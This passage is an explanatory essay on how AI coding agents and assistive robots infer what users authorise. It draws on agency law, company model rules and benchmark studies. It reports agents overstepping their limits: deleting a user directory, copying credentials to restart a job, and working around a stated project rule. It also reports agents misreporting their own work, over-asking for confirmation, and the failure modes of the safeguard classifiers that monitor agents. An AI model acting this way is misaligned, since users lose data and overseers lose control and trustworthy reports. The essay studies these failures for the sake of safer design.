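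People who act for others must work out what their instructions permit, and the law has a test for this. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law, calls the person who gives the instructions the principal. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, gives the agent authority to do what the principal has expressly or implicitly asked for, as well as acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. For example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console.

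An agent's reading of an instruction is reasonable if it gives the words a meaning the agent knows the principal gives them. If the agent knows of no such meaning, the test is how a reasonable person in its position would read the words in context. For example, if an agent knows that a team has always used "clean up" to include the server, it may have authority to delete branches there. Deleting them would be much harder to defend if the agent had only the four-word instruction to go on.

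An authorised act can have a consequence that the principal didn't authorise. In one of the section's illustrations, a photographer tells a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. The manager understands that this doesn't include making other agreements on the photographer's behalf. One cheque has a line printed on the back stating that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. Because the manager knows the limit, giving up those claims would exceed the manager's authority, even though the photographer asked for cheques to be endorsed. Coding agents often face the same difficulty, because a routine command can have an effect that the user didn't mention.

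Permission can also lapse. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Under this rule, a coding agent told to delete a particular branch should stop and report back if it discovers that the branch holds the only copy of someone's work.

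The Restatement also treats permission separately from purpose. An agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority. But an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes while performing assigned work, and the employee leaves the "scope of employment" only by doing something independent that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. An employee who exceeds their authority in order to help may therefore breach their duty, and because they meant to help, the employer may still have to pay for the damage.

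These rules apply to people, so they don't directly govern software. They also depend heavily on custom. A reasonable person knows that an auctioneer accepts bids, because auctioneers always have, but people have few settled expectations about what a coding agent may do with a vague request. However, an agent can look up the owner of a job in seconds, so it would be fair to expect it to check more and assume less than a person who would need an afternoon for the same check.

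### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes a case very similar to the branches example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this as pursuing the wrong objective after misunderstanding the task. To prevent this, OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate.

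The *Model Spec* also restricts where permission can come from. OpenAI, the developer of an application and the user can all give instructions, in that order of priority. Files, web pages and program output have no authority unless one of those three delegates it to them, so a note in a project folder can't by itself authorise a deletion. The assistant's own earlier messages have no authority either, so an agent that announces "I'll tidy the server next" doesn't gain permission to do it just because the user says nothing.

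This is the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how assistants describe their abilities, and none is about the scope of a task.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Anthropic deliberately leaves open what counts as too literal or too liberal. *Claude new constitution* argues that models have to apply broad principles in situations nobody foresaw, and that rules can work badly when a model follows them too rigidly. It acknowledges that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and keeps some for especially high stakes.

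Anthropic relies much more on rules for Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier has over twenty rules for blocking actions, and a general principle that anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That principle would stop the driver with the package from buying petrol. Anthropic avoids this problem by letting the agent edit files inside the project, install software the project already lists as required, and send its work to the branch it is using. These are incidental acts of ordinary programming, so Anthropic has in effect written down some of the customs that a court would otherwise have to identify.

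All three standards interpret a user's words in context, and none permits an act merely because it serves the user's goal. All three would probably rule out deleting the remote branches or a stranger's job. They differ on acts that are fairly safe and fairly likely to be welcome, such as deleting several merged branches from the user's laptop. An American court might well consider that authorised, Anthropic's classifier would require a clearer instruction, and the *Model Spec* lets the assistant decide whether it's worth asking the user.

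Even a strict standard depends on recognising consent correctly. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through. In most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push, which replaces the history of a branch on the server. In other cases, it took a user's single earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that was a net improvement.

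The Restatement has a more exact rule for a related problem, when a principal consents to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as the agent profiting from a deal. The agent must first disclose the facts that would affect the principal's decision, and the consent must cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the work. Neither of the classifier's inferences would meet that standard. "Clean up the PR" doesn't show that the user knew the branch's history would be replaced, and a user who approves one action hasn't thereby approved every action like it.

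Delegation makes consent even harder to trace. A coding agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which receives the instructions as if a user had written them, so everything in them looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the first agent delegates, while the classifier can still compare the instructions with what the user asked for.

### What developers object to

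Anthropic's log contains only incidents that people at one company noticed. Tang and colleagues looked for a wider range of failures in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Developers worked with the agent in a code editor in about 60% of the sessions and from the command line in the rest.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole and listed the episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. It had to support each episode with quotations. In a second pass, the model discarded episodes that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of the original 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The model then labelled what had gone wrong, sometimes with more than one label:

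| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer intended | 26.95% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
| It went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.20% |
| It issued a malformed command | 2.87% |

The largest category includes some serious overreach, such as destructive commands that the developer hadn't authorised. In a milder case, a developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column accept empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration. But the category also includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. These agents broke a constraint by doing too little, so the 38.33% can't be used to measure overreach.

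The 10.20% is closer to one. In these episodes, agents typically treated a question as permission to change code, or a narrow task as permission to add things nobody wanted. In 39% of them, the agent was also labelled as having misread the developer's intention. The other 61%, about 1,000 episodes, don't have that label, which suggests that agents often overreach even when they have understood the goal. This isn't proof, because the model labelled only the most central features of each episode.

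Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of the misread intentions to underspecified requests, where the developer left out something important and the agent filled the gap with a plausible but wrong choice. One developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down the page. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Both designs divide up a long list, and the request fit both equally well, so the agent had to rely on its prior, as the robot arm did after one unclear push of the joystick.

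The developer in that example objected only that the agent had built the wrong thing, not that it had treated a question as an instruction. A rule that questions never authorise changes would therefore delay some work that users want. The 44.10% figure is also less exact than it looks. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's labels for causes matched the experts' agreed answer 72% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other only 65% of the time.

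### Complaints that never reach the log

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer said something about it. A developer who undoes a change, rewrites the code by hand or gives up on the session may leave no message. Going by the published percentages, the second pass discarded about 2,000 records that the first had flagged because an agent did something unrequested, but in which the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. Some of those developers may have been pleased with the extra work, and others may not have noticed it.

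Unreported failures also distort the comparison between categories. Tang and colleagues expect developers to mention a broken constraint or an overreach more often than a small coding error, which they can fix themselves in the editor. Suppose agents overreach 100 times and make 100 small errors. If developers complain about 80 of the overreaches and 40 of the errors, the logs will contain twice as many complaints about overreaches as about errors, although the two were equally common. The failure count is therefore too low, and the share due to overreach may be too high.

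*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counted objections more broadly. An early version of its collection supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions, and by September 2026 the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions. In those with Claude Code, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% counting interruptions. One developer asked the agent to update a project's description file, but it started running installation commands. The developer interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

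By contrast, Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions. The definitions probably explain most of the difference. One episode can include several complaints, and Tang and colleagues excluded those with weak evidence. Baumann and colleagues count a message as a correction even if it only supplies missing information or suggests another approach. Some of their 46% is therefore people working out what they want, so the figure is not a failure rate for agents.

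Still, Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, so developers corrected the agent far more often than it asked them questions. Developers also interrupted unusually often when the agent had just finished planning and was about to start work, so some may have been objecting to its method rather than the goal. Like Tang and colleagues, Baumann and colleagues miss the worst sessions, because the logging tool publishes a session only when the developer saves some of the resulting work.

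### A deleted user directory

Most of the failures that Tang and colleagues found did little lasting damage. In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust, and in another 8.44% the damage was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused hard-to-reverse damage, and most of those involved an agent crossing an explicit limit, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation. The severity labels were the least reliable, matching the experts' answers 64% of the time, but a second model's labels also put the hard-to-reverse cases below 2%.

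*SNARE* (2026), a benchmark for overreach, mentions recent incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases. One of Tang and colleagues' 11 episodes, which they quote from the session itself, is similar. A developer wanted to let people log in to an application without a password. The application kept its accounts in a user pool, a directory hosted by Amazon's Cognito service. The developer managed the pool with Terraform, a program that changes cloud services to match a written configuration. To change some settings, Terraform has to delete the existing version and create a new one.

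The agent made a configuration change that replaced the user pool. The developer swore at it repeatedly and told it that it had destroyed users' data. The agent then made another change that would have deleted the pool again, but an error message revealed this in time. The agent replied that it needed to "STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely". The developer reverted the code, had to recover the system by hand, and told the agent to do nothing but plan a safe recovery.

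Tang and colleagues label this a broken constraint, but their summary describes a limit that the agent should have inferred once the data loss was visible. That criticism fits the second attempt, but the first deletion looks more like what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, in which an agent misjudges how far an action's effects will reach. The task included changing the login settings but not deleting every account, much as the photographer's manager could endorse a cheque but not give up a legal claim. Terraform can list what it will delete before deleting it, so the agent could have discovered the problem by reading that list.

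### Why agents overreach

The companies that build these models have reported overreach too. Lim and Neo quote OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, sometimes "went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running". In one case, a user had asked the model only to keep a job alive, and when the job stalled, the model copied access credentials to another machine to restart it. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as excessively proactive and prone to unexpected decisions when it met a minor problem or an unclear request. Anthropic's log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's credentials to an internal cluster and another that tried to alter a live database. Outsiders can't examine the internal records behind the OpenAI and Anthropic reports, so these examples show that overreach happens but not how often.

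In several of these cases, the agent had met an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped it from finishing. Moonshot suspects, plausibly, that training on long tasks is responsible. Suppose a model earns 1 point in training for completing a task and 0 for stopping to report that it lacks permission. If the grader checks only the finished work, the model learns to continue without permission. A penalty for overreach helps only if the grader detects it often enough. If detected overreach scores −4 instead of 1, overreaching still earns a higher average score than stopping whenever the grader misses more than 80% of cases.

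Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that training may reward working code more than respecting a developer's constraints or reporting work honestly, because tests can show whether code works, while the other two are harder to measure. They point out that between February 2025 and April 2026, faulty code made up a falling share of episodes, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share.

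The rising share of broken constraints is weaker evidence than it seems. If agents make 50 coding errors and break 50 constraints, and better models then halve the coding errors, broken constraints rise from 50% to 67% of the total even though agents break just as many. The rate of episodes per turn fell during the period, and so did the share in which agents went beyond the request on their own initiative. The figures are consistent with models improving faster at coding than at following constraints, but they don't show that rewards were the reason.

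Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the broken constraints to a failure to follow instructions, which largely restates the problem. In a smaller number of cases, the agent followed its habits over an explicit preference, as when a developer asked for a minimal script and the agent added checks for data the developer had already validated. In others, the agent had lost track of something the developer said earlier. For over a quarter of all episodes, they couldn't identify a cause from the log.

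Some overreach may happen because nobody stated the limit. Lim and Neo tested this with a file that the agent had no permission to change. Without further instructions, an agent might reasonably assume that the permission setting was a mistake and correct it, and all three models usually did. Lim and Neo then added a written project rule against altering such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for a way to make the change anyway.

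When an agent may disregard a limit it has understood, something else has to enforce that limit. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages but withholds the agent's explanations, since an agent could argue persuasively that the user had implicitly approved. Anthropic also tried a version that used only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for. The same command can be an overreach in one session and what the user requested in another, so no check can judge permission from the action alone.

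## Showing the inference and letting the user correct it

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a mug when its user wants the pill bottle next to it. To correct the arm, the user has to see that it has chosen the mug before the hand closes, and be able to redirect it without more effort than the correction is worth. Otherwise, the mistake will probably stand. When the two objects are close together, the arm's path to either one looks the same for most of the reach, so the user may not notice the mistake until late. A user whose tremor makes the arm hard to redirect may notice in time and still settle for the mug.

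How late is too late depends on what the system got wrong. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave AI agents tasks with an important detail missing, then supplied it partway through in a message worded like a user's afterthought. In one set of tasks, when the missing detail was the goal, agents succeeded 78% of the time if the message came a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths and 44% at the halfway point. Without the message they succeeded 40% of the time. (A success meant solving the task at least once in three attempts.)

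When the missing detail was an input, such as which data to use, an early message helped less, raising success from 33% to 46%, but the benefit shrank more slowly as the message came later. A message 90% of the way through cut success to 25%, so a late correction can be worse than none. These averages come from small numbers of tasks, but the pattern makes sense because almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, while only some steps depend on a particular file.

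### Displaying the inferred goal

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (*What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 2026) tested whether people steer a robot better when they know what it has inferred. They used their earlier camera-based system and changed only how it reported its guesses. A tablet either drew a box around the most likely target or boxed every candidate with its name and confidence score. A voice in the headphones either named the new target when the robot's guess changed or read out the confidence score of every object above 40%.

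Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus moved the arm with joysticks. In one task they put bottles and condiments on two shelves, and in the other they sorted items from a cluttered table into recycling bins. They did both tasks with each display, with the same assistance but no display, and with the joysticks alone.

With every display, the robot's inferred goal was correct significantly more of the time and changed less often. The inference method was the same throughout, so the improvement came from what the users did. Someone who sees the box land on the wrong bottle can push more clearly towards the right one. No display did significantly better than the others on either measure, so showing the current goal was enough.

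The displays differed more in what people thought of them:

| Preferred condition | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| One box on the screen | 24% | 48% |
| All candidates with scores | 52% | 16% |
| Short spoken cue | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken confidence scores | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance without a display | 8% | 4% |
| Joysticks alone | 4% | 8% |

In the tidy shelving task, about half the participants preferred seeing all the scores, but on the cluttered table the single box was the most popular, chosen by just under half. One person found the spoken scores "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". People can look at a screen when they choose, whereas speech continues while they are trying to steer. Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Belsare and colleagues do not report completion times, so it is unclear whether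 the displays slowed people down or sped them up.

### Motion that reveals the goal

A robot can also show its guess by the way it moves, which needs no screen. The arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy* takes the goal it considers likeliest and scores each possible movement by how clearly it points to that goal:

legibility = ln P(movement | inferred goal) − ln P(movement | most easily confused goal)

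The probabilities come from the noisily rational model that the robot also uses to interpret its user. Suppose a straight reach has a probability of 0.30 if the goal is the pill bottle and 0.28 if it is the mug, for a legibility of about 0.07. Swinging out to the bottle's far side might have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.10, for a legibility of about 0.92. The robot weighs legibility against how close each movement brings it to the goal, so it will take a slightly longer path if that path is much clearer.

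Twenty people tried the method in a simulation with two targets in almost the same direction. Halfway through, the simulation paused and they had to say which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they answered correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 96% with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with a high weight. But they rated collaboration no higher with the high weight than with the moderate one, and some found the robot too assertive.

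Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their average joystick input by 27% but lengthened a reach by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Because people steered for longer, their total input fell by less, roughly 18% based on the group averages. They rated legible motion much more intuitive, at 8.3 out of 10 compared with 5.1.

The study did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should expose the error sooner, but the user's share of control falls from 60% to as little as 20% as the robot becomes more confident and approaches its goal. In the simulation, the user and the robot had the same top speed, so a user with a 20% share could not stop the robot by pushing straight against it. They would have to keep pushing until the robot changed its inference. If they let go, the robot would take full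 control.

Legible motion also needs room to swing wide. If the mug stands directly in front of the bottle, a box on a screen would probably show the robot's choice more clearly than any movement could.

### Approving commands and approving plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They do so even though each prompt shows an action before it takes effect and is easy to refuse, which seems to be all a user needs to correct a mistake. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

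Most of the commands may have deserved approval, so Anthropic also commissioned a test with a command that clearly didn't. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

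Anthropic was comparing the prompts with its own product, an automated check that it was about to make the default, so it had an interest in the prompts doing badly. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, so a mistake would have done them little harm. And because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the decline was measured across different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

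People did considerably better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who had to approve each action let through 40% of the overreaching ones. But seven of the 18 actions were overreaching, so people had more reason to stay alert than they would with one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Writing rules for the agent in advance didn't help. In the initial sample, people who wrote rules blocked about 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action.

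Attention also seems to fade over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. Some of the change may be justified trust, if reviewers had learned which agents did good work.

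Being careful in general offers little protection against approving an agent's actions too quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the others was 67%, which wasn't significantly different. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Telling people about the dangers is therefore unlikely to be enough.

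One problem is that prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of changes give users the most information, while the most common prompt, a single line showing only the command, gives the least.

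A plan also comes at a better time than a single command, and it describes what the agent thinks the user wants. The developer who asked for pagination and got infinite scroll could have caught the mistake by reading a plan. Wu and colleagues' respondents stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. A plan can show most of these problems, which are seldom visible in a single command.

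Still, the 39% doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Someone may reject a sound plan because reading it gave them a better idea, and a long plan contains more to disagree with than one command does. People can also miss a harmful step in a plan that looks sound. The developer whose user accounts the agent deleted might well have approved a plan to "change the login settings".

Users may therefore need to check again while the agent is working. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents commonly let people inspect only the final result, but the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm at points along the way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend showing whether an action can be reversed and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people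 may just be tired. They also want users to be able to reject either one action or a whole approach. A programmer who refuses a command that deletes a branch could then specify whether the agent should choose another branch or stop deleting branches altogether.

### Noticing that something is missing

A plan exposes a wrong assumption only if the user spots it. A question tells the user exactly what information is missing, but the agent first has to notice that it's missing. In *Ambig-SWE* (first titled *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to remove much of the detail from 500 real reports of software problems. A second model played a user who had the full report and could answer questions.

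In one test, agents received either the full or the shortened report and could choose whether to ask questions. They almost never did unless their instructions mentioned asking. When the instructions said that asking was critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 82% of the shortened reports and 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Llama 3.1 70B asked on more than 90% of both kinds, so its questions didn't indicate whether it had noticed missing information.

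In another test, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. This raised success on the shortened reports by up to 74% relative to working without answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full reports. Claude asked roughly four questions per report and Qwen roughly six, but they gained similar amounts of information. Claude read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. The shortened reports lacked more technical detail than vague reports usually do, so the benefit of asking may be smaller in practice.

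Newer models gain even more from asking questions when a job starts with very little information. *SWE-Clar* adapted 100 paid freelance jobs in which the client's first request left out essential requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them without asking questions, 49% after questioning a simulated client, and 75% when it had all the requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%.

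The agents could ask unlimited questions, but they stopped too soon. Across nine models, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, on average, when the agent started coding. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found the same problem in agents that write database queries. Their accuracy rose from 64.9% when they had to ask two questions to 88.9% when they had to ask ten, though each extra question helped less.

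Some gaps appear only once the work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with three to five gaps each, many of which an agent can find only by exploring the files or database. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had full information but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%.

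These drops make Claude's judgement look worse than it was, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. In the database tasks, Claude asked about 61% of the gaps. If a task has four gaps and the agent has an independent 61% chance of asking about each, it will resolve all four only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues scored the tasks over three attempts, and the agent would resolve all four gaps in at least one attempt about 36% of the time, close to the 39% they observed.

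When Claude could read only the task description, it asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. This fits with the earlier finding from *SWE-Clar* that agents do better when they finish asking questions before they write code, because those agents could inspect the project first. The best order is probably to inspect the project, ask questions, and then make changes.

Left to themselves, agents often ask later than that. Gulati and colleagues also observed three models in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, but its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the time the other two typically asked, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value.

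Agents don't seem to become much more cautious when the stakes rise, either. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, 2026) tested 69 kinds of maintenance job, including deleting stale branches, each with 32 wordings. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or changed more than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs. They were barely less likely to act when the wording put the job on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread. An agent that weighed harm against benefit would have needed much more confidence before acting there.

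How often agents ask for clarification can depend on the software that controls them. In *AM-Bench* (2026), they asked 26.6% of the time under one such program and 8.5% to 10.7% of the time under the others. Training helps too. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model on either software or database tasks and found that its judgement improved on the other kind as well.

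The simulated users in these studies answer immediately and never tire of questions. Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. If an agent asked developers ten questions about every job, they might start answering as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved commands.

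### Matching the correction to the completion

For a robot arm in motion, a continuous display suits the user better than a question because they can correct the arm by steering, without stopping. A single box on a screen is a sensible default, and legible motion is useful when the user needs to keep watching the arm. But a clear push against the robot should always stop it, however high its confidence in the inferred goal.

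A suggested word or line of code shows the user what the system has inferred, and they can correct it by typing something else, so asking for confirmation would only add work. Short suggestions are the easiest to check, and blanks left in a suggestion draw attention to the parts the system is unsure of. Autocorrection needs to visibly mark the changed word, since the user may be looking at the keys and miss the change.

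A communication aid or neuroprosthesis may misread a user's corrections as easily as their commands. A separate way to say "stop", such as a switch or an eye movement, would therefore help the user more than more questions would.

Whether a coding agent should ask questions, show a plan, or start editing depends on what the request leaves open and what a mistake would do. If the goal is unclear, the agent should read the project and then ask the few questions that matter most before it changes anything. If the goal is clear but the job is large, a plan lets the user check the approach. The agent can make edits that are easy to undo without approval, as long as it shows what it changed.

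The assistant can then reserve approval prompts for the rare actions that are hard to reverse. A user who sees two prompts a day is more likely to read them than one who sees fifty an hour, especially if each describes the effect in plain words. For "clean up old branches", the prompt might read, "This will delete 14 branches from the shared server. Three contain work that exists nowhere else."

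## How to test whether completions follow the user's intention

Researchers cannot observe a user's intention directly, so they compare completions with something they can observe. They may tell participants what to aim for, look at what users objected to afterwards, or decide in advance which actions go beyond the request. Each of these methods misses some mistakes.

### Three substitutes for the intention

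The clearest test is to assign the user a target. Downey and colleagues told a participant which of two cubes to lift and counted how often the robot arm lifted the other one, and Lee and colleagues told people which target to hit. But someone who wants the left cube only because a researcher said so won't decide to push it instead, change their mind, or want something that isn't on the table. The test therefore covers only intentions the researcher thought of, which the system's designer probably thought of too.

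A test can also assign a target that the agent has no way to infer. Ji and colleagues gave each maintenance job one correct action and kept it the same while they made the wording vaguer. When the wording identified a single target, agents that acted took the correct action and no other in 67.9% of runs. This fell to 8.6% when the wording, such as "the old one", fitted several candidates. No agent could have known which candidate the researchers had in mind, so the 8.6% measures guessing rather than skill at inference. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that allowing only one correct action may exclude reasonable alternatives.

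Later corrections are valuable evidence because they come from people with goals of their own. But Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions showed that some developers fix the assistant's mistakes without complaining, so a count of complaints misses those mistakes. Someone whose opinion changed because of a suggestion also sees nothing to correct. And a correction may mean only that the user has had a new idea, in which case the original completion was right.

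The third substitute is a scope that the test designer fixes in advance. A program can then check thousands of runs against it and catch overreach that no user would have noticed. However, the designer's limits may be stricter or more lenient than those of the people who make such requests.

### Setting traps

*Overeager Coding Agents* (May 2026) uses the third substitute. Its test generator, OverEager-Gen, builds each scenario from an ordinary request, a folder of files and a set of traps. A trap is a rule that fires when the agent does something the researchers consider out of scope, such as deleting an old settings file during a tidy-up. A run counts as overeager if at least one trap fires, whether or not the agent finishes the task.

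The researchers started with 101 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach, from deleting too much to collecting passwords. They tied each kind to at least three outside sources, such as security standards and reported incidents. A program then made five variants of each scenario by changing the wording, the files, the irrelevant material, the traps and how clearly the scenario stated the limits.

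Next, the program checked that the traps distinguished caution from overreach. It compared cautious, moderate and overeager scripts for the same task. Any trap that one script set off also had to be set off by the less cautious scripts, and the overeager script had to set off at least one trap that the cautious script did not. In one cleanup scenario, the cautious script deleted only temporary files and set off no traps. The moderate script also deleted a file from a folder called "legacy", which set off one trap. The overeager script deleted that whole folder and another one, which set off two.

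The check is meant to remove scenarios that would give careful and careless agents the same score. It removed none, because the program rejected only five of the 505 variants, all duplicates. Passing the check shows only that the scripts and the traps fit together, and a user might still be happy with what the "overeager" script did.

The finished benchmark has 500 scenarios, and the researchers ran about 7,500 tests on four agent products with six models. They recorded the agents' commands, tracked the changes the agents made with their own editing tools, and compared the files before and after each run.

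### Telling the agent its limits

Stating in the prompt what the user has consented to can change what a test measures. The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 hand-picked scenarios, identical except that only one included this statement. When Claude Code ran GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the overeager rate, the share of scenarios in which the assistant set off a trap, from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76). With two other models, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% and from 3.9% to 21.1%.

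A test that tells an agent what is off limits mostly measures whether it can follow those limits. That is useful to know, but users rarely list the limits, so an agent that passes may still be poor at working them out for itself.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the full set of 500 scenarios, where other features varied too, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overreached 14.4% of the time when the limits were not stated and 11.8% when they were. That difference of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. Results on the smaller set also varied between runs. Without stated limits, one model overreached 21.1% of the time in one run and 6.6% in another.

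Rates varied widely between agent products. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%, depending on the model, while OpenHands ranged from 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. The researchers attribute the gap to OpenHands asking before it continues. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than the others did, so its low rate wasn't due to inaction. The researchers had switched off confirmation prompts in every product, so these rates don't describe an agent whose user approves each command.

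### Whose limits are they?

Two people re-examined 50 of the runs. The traps had flagged 25 of them as overeager, while one person flagged 15 and the other 19. The two people agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both could see the traps' results while judging, which may have made their answers more similar.

All the runs that the traps wrongly flagged came from one kind of scenario, about programs that use a file while something else may be changing it. The rule for these scenarios could flag a run even when there was nothing to find. In a repeat run of Claude Code with GLM-4.6, these scenarios made up 15 of the 500 but accounted for 11 of the 62 flagged runs, so a single bad rule can noticeably raise the overall rate of flagged runs.

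A rule can also work as written and still differ from what people want. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains pairs of scenarios with the same proposed action but different instructions. In one pair, an assistant is about to move a meeting, and the user has asked either for the move or only for a check for calendar conflicts. Three computer science students judged whether the assistant should go ahead. They voted in favour 80.6% of the time when the instruction asked for the action and 52.8% of the time when it didn't. In 8 of the 12 cases where it didn't, the majority said the assistant should act.

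The same change was close to an absolute limit for the ten models in the study, each of which acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. A test that counted every unrequested action as overreach would score these models highly for holding back where most of the students would have acted. Three students are too few to represent users in general, and they often disagreed with each other, which is a problem for any test with a single right answer.

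One remedy is to base the limits on cases where someone actually objected. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's confidential code there from the user's account. The agent also finds the correct fix, so the researchers record both that it completed the task and that it exceeded its authorisation.

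Across 6,864 runs, agents acted outside their authorisation 19.2% of the time. They did so about as often when the action caused direct harm (17.9%) as when it didn't (20.8%), so testing only for direct harm would miss many cases. The limits on their authorisation are better grounded than invented ones, although 242 of the 286 tasks are variations on the original cases, and nobody had complained about those variations.

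### Scenarios that adapt to the agent

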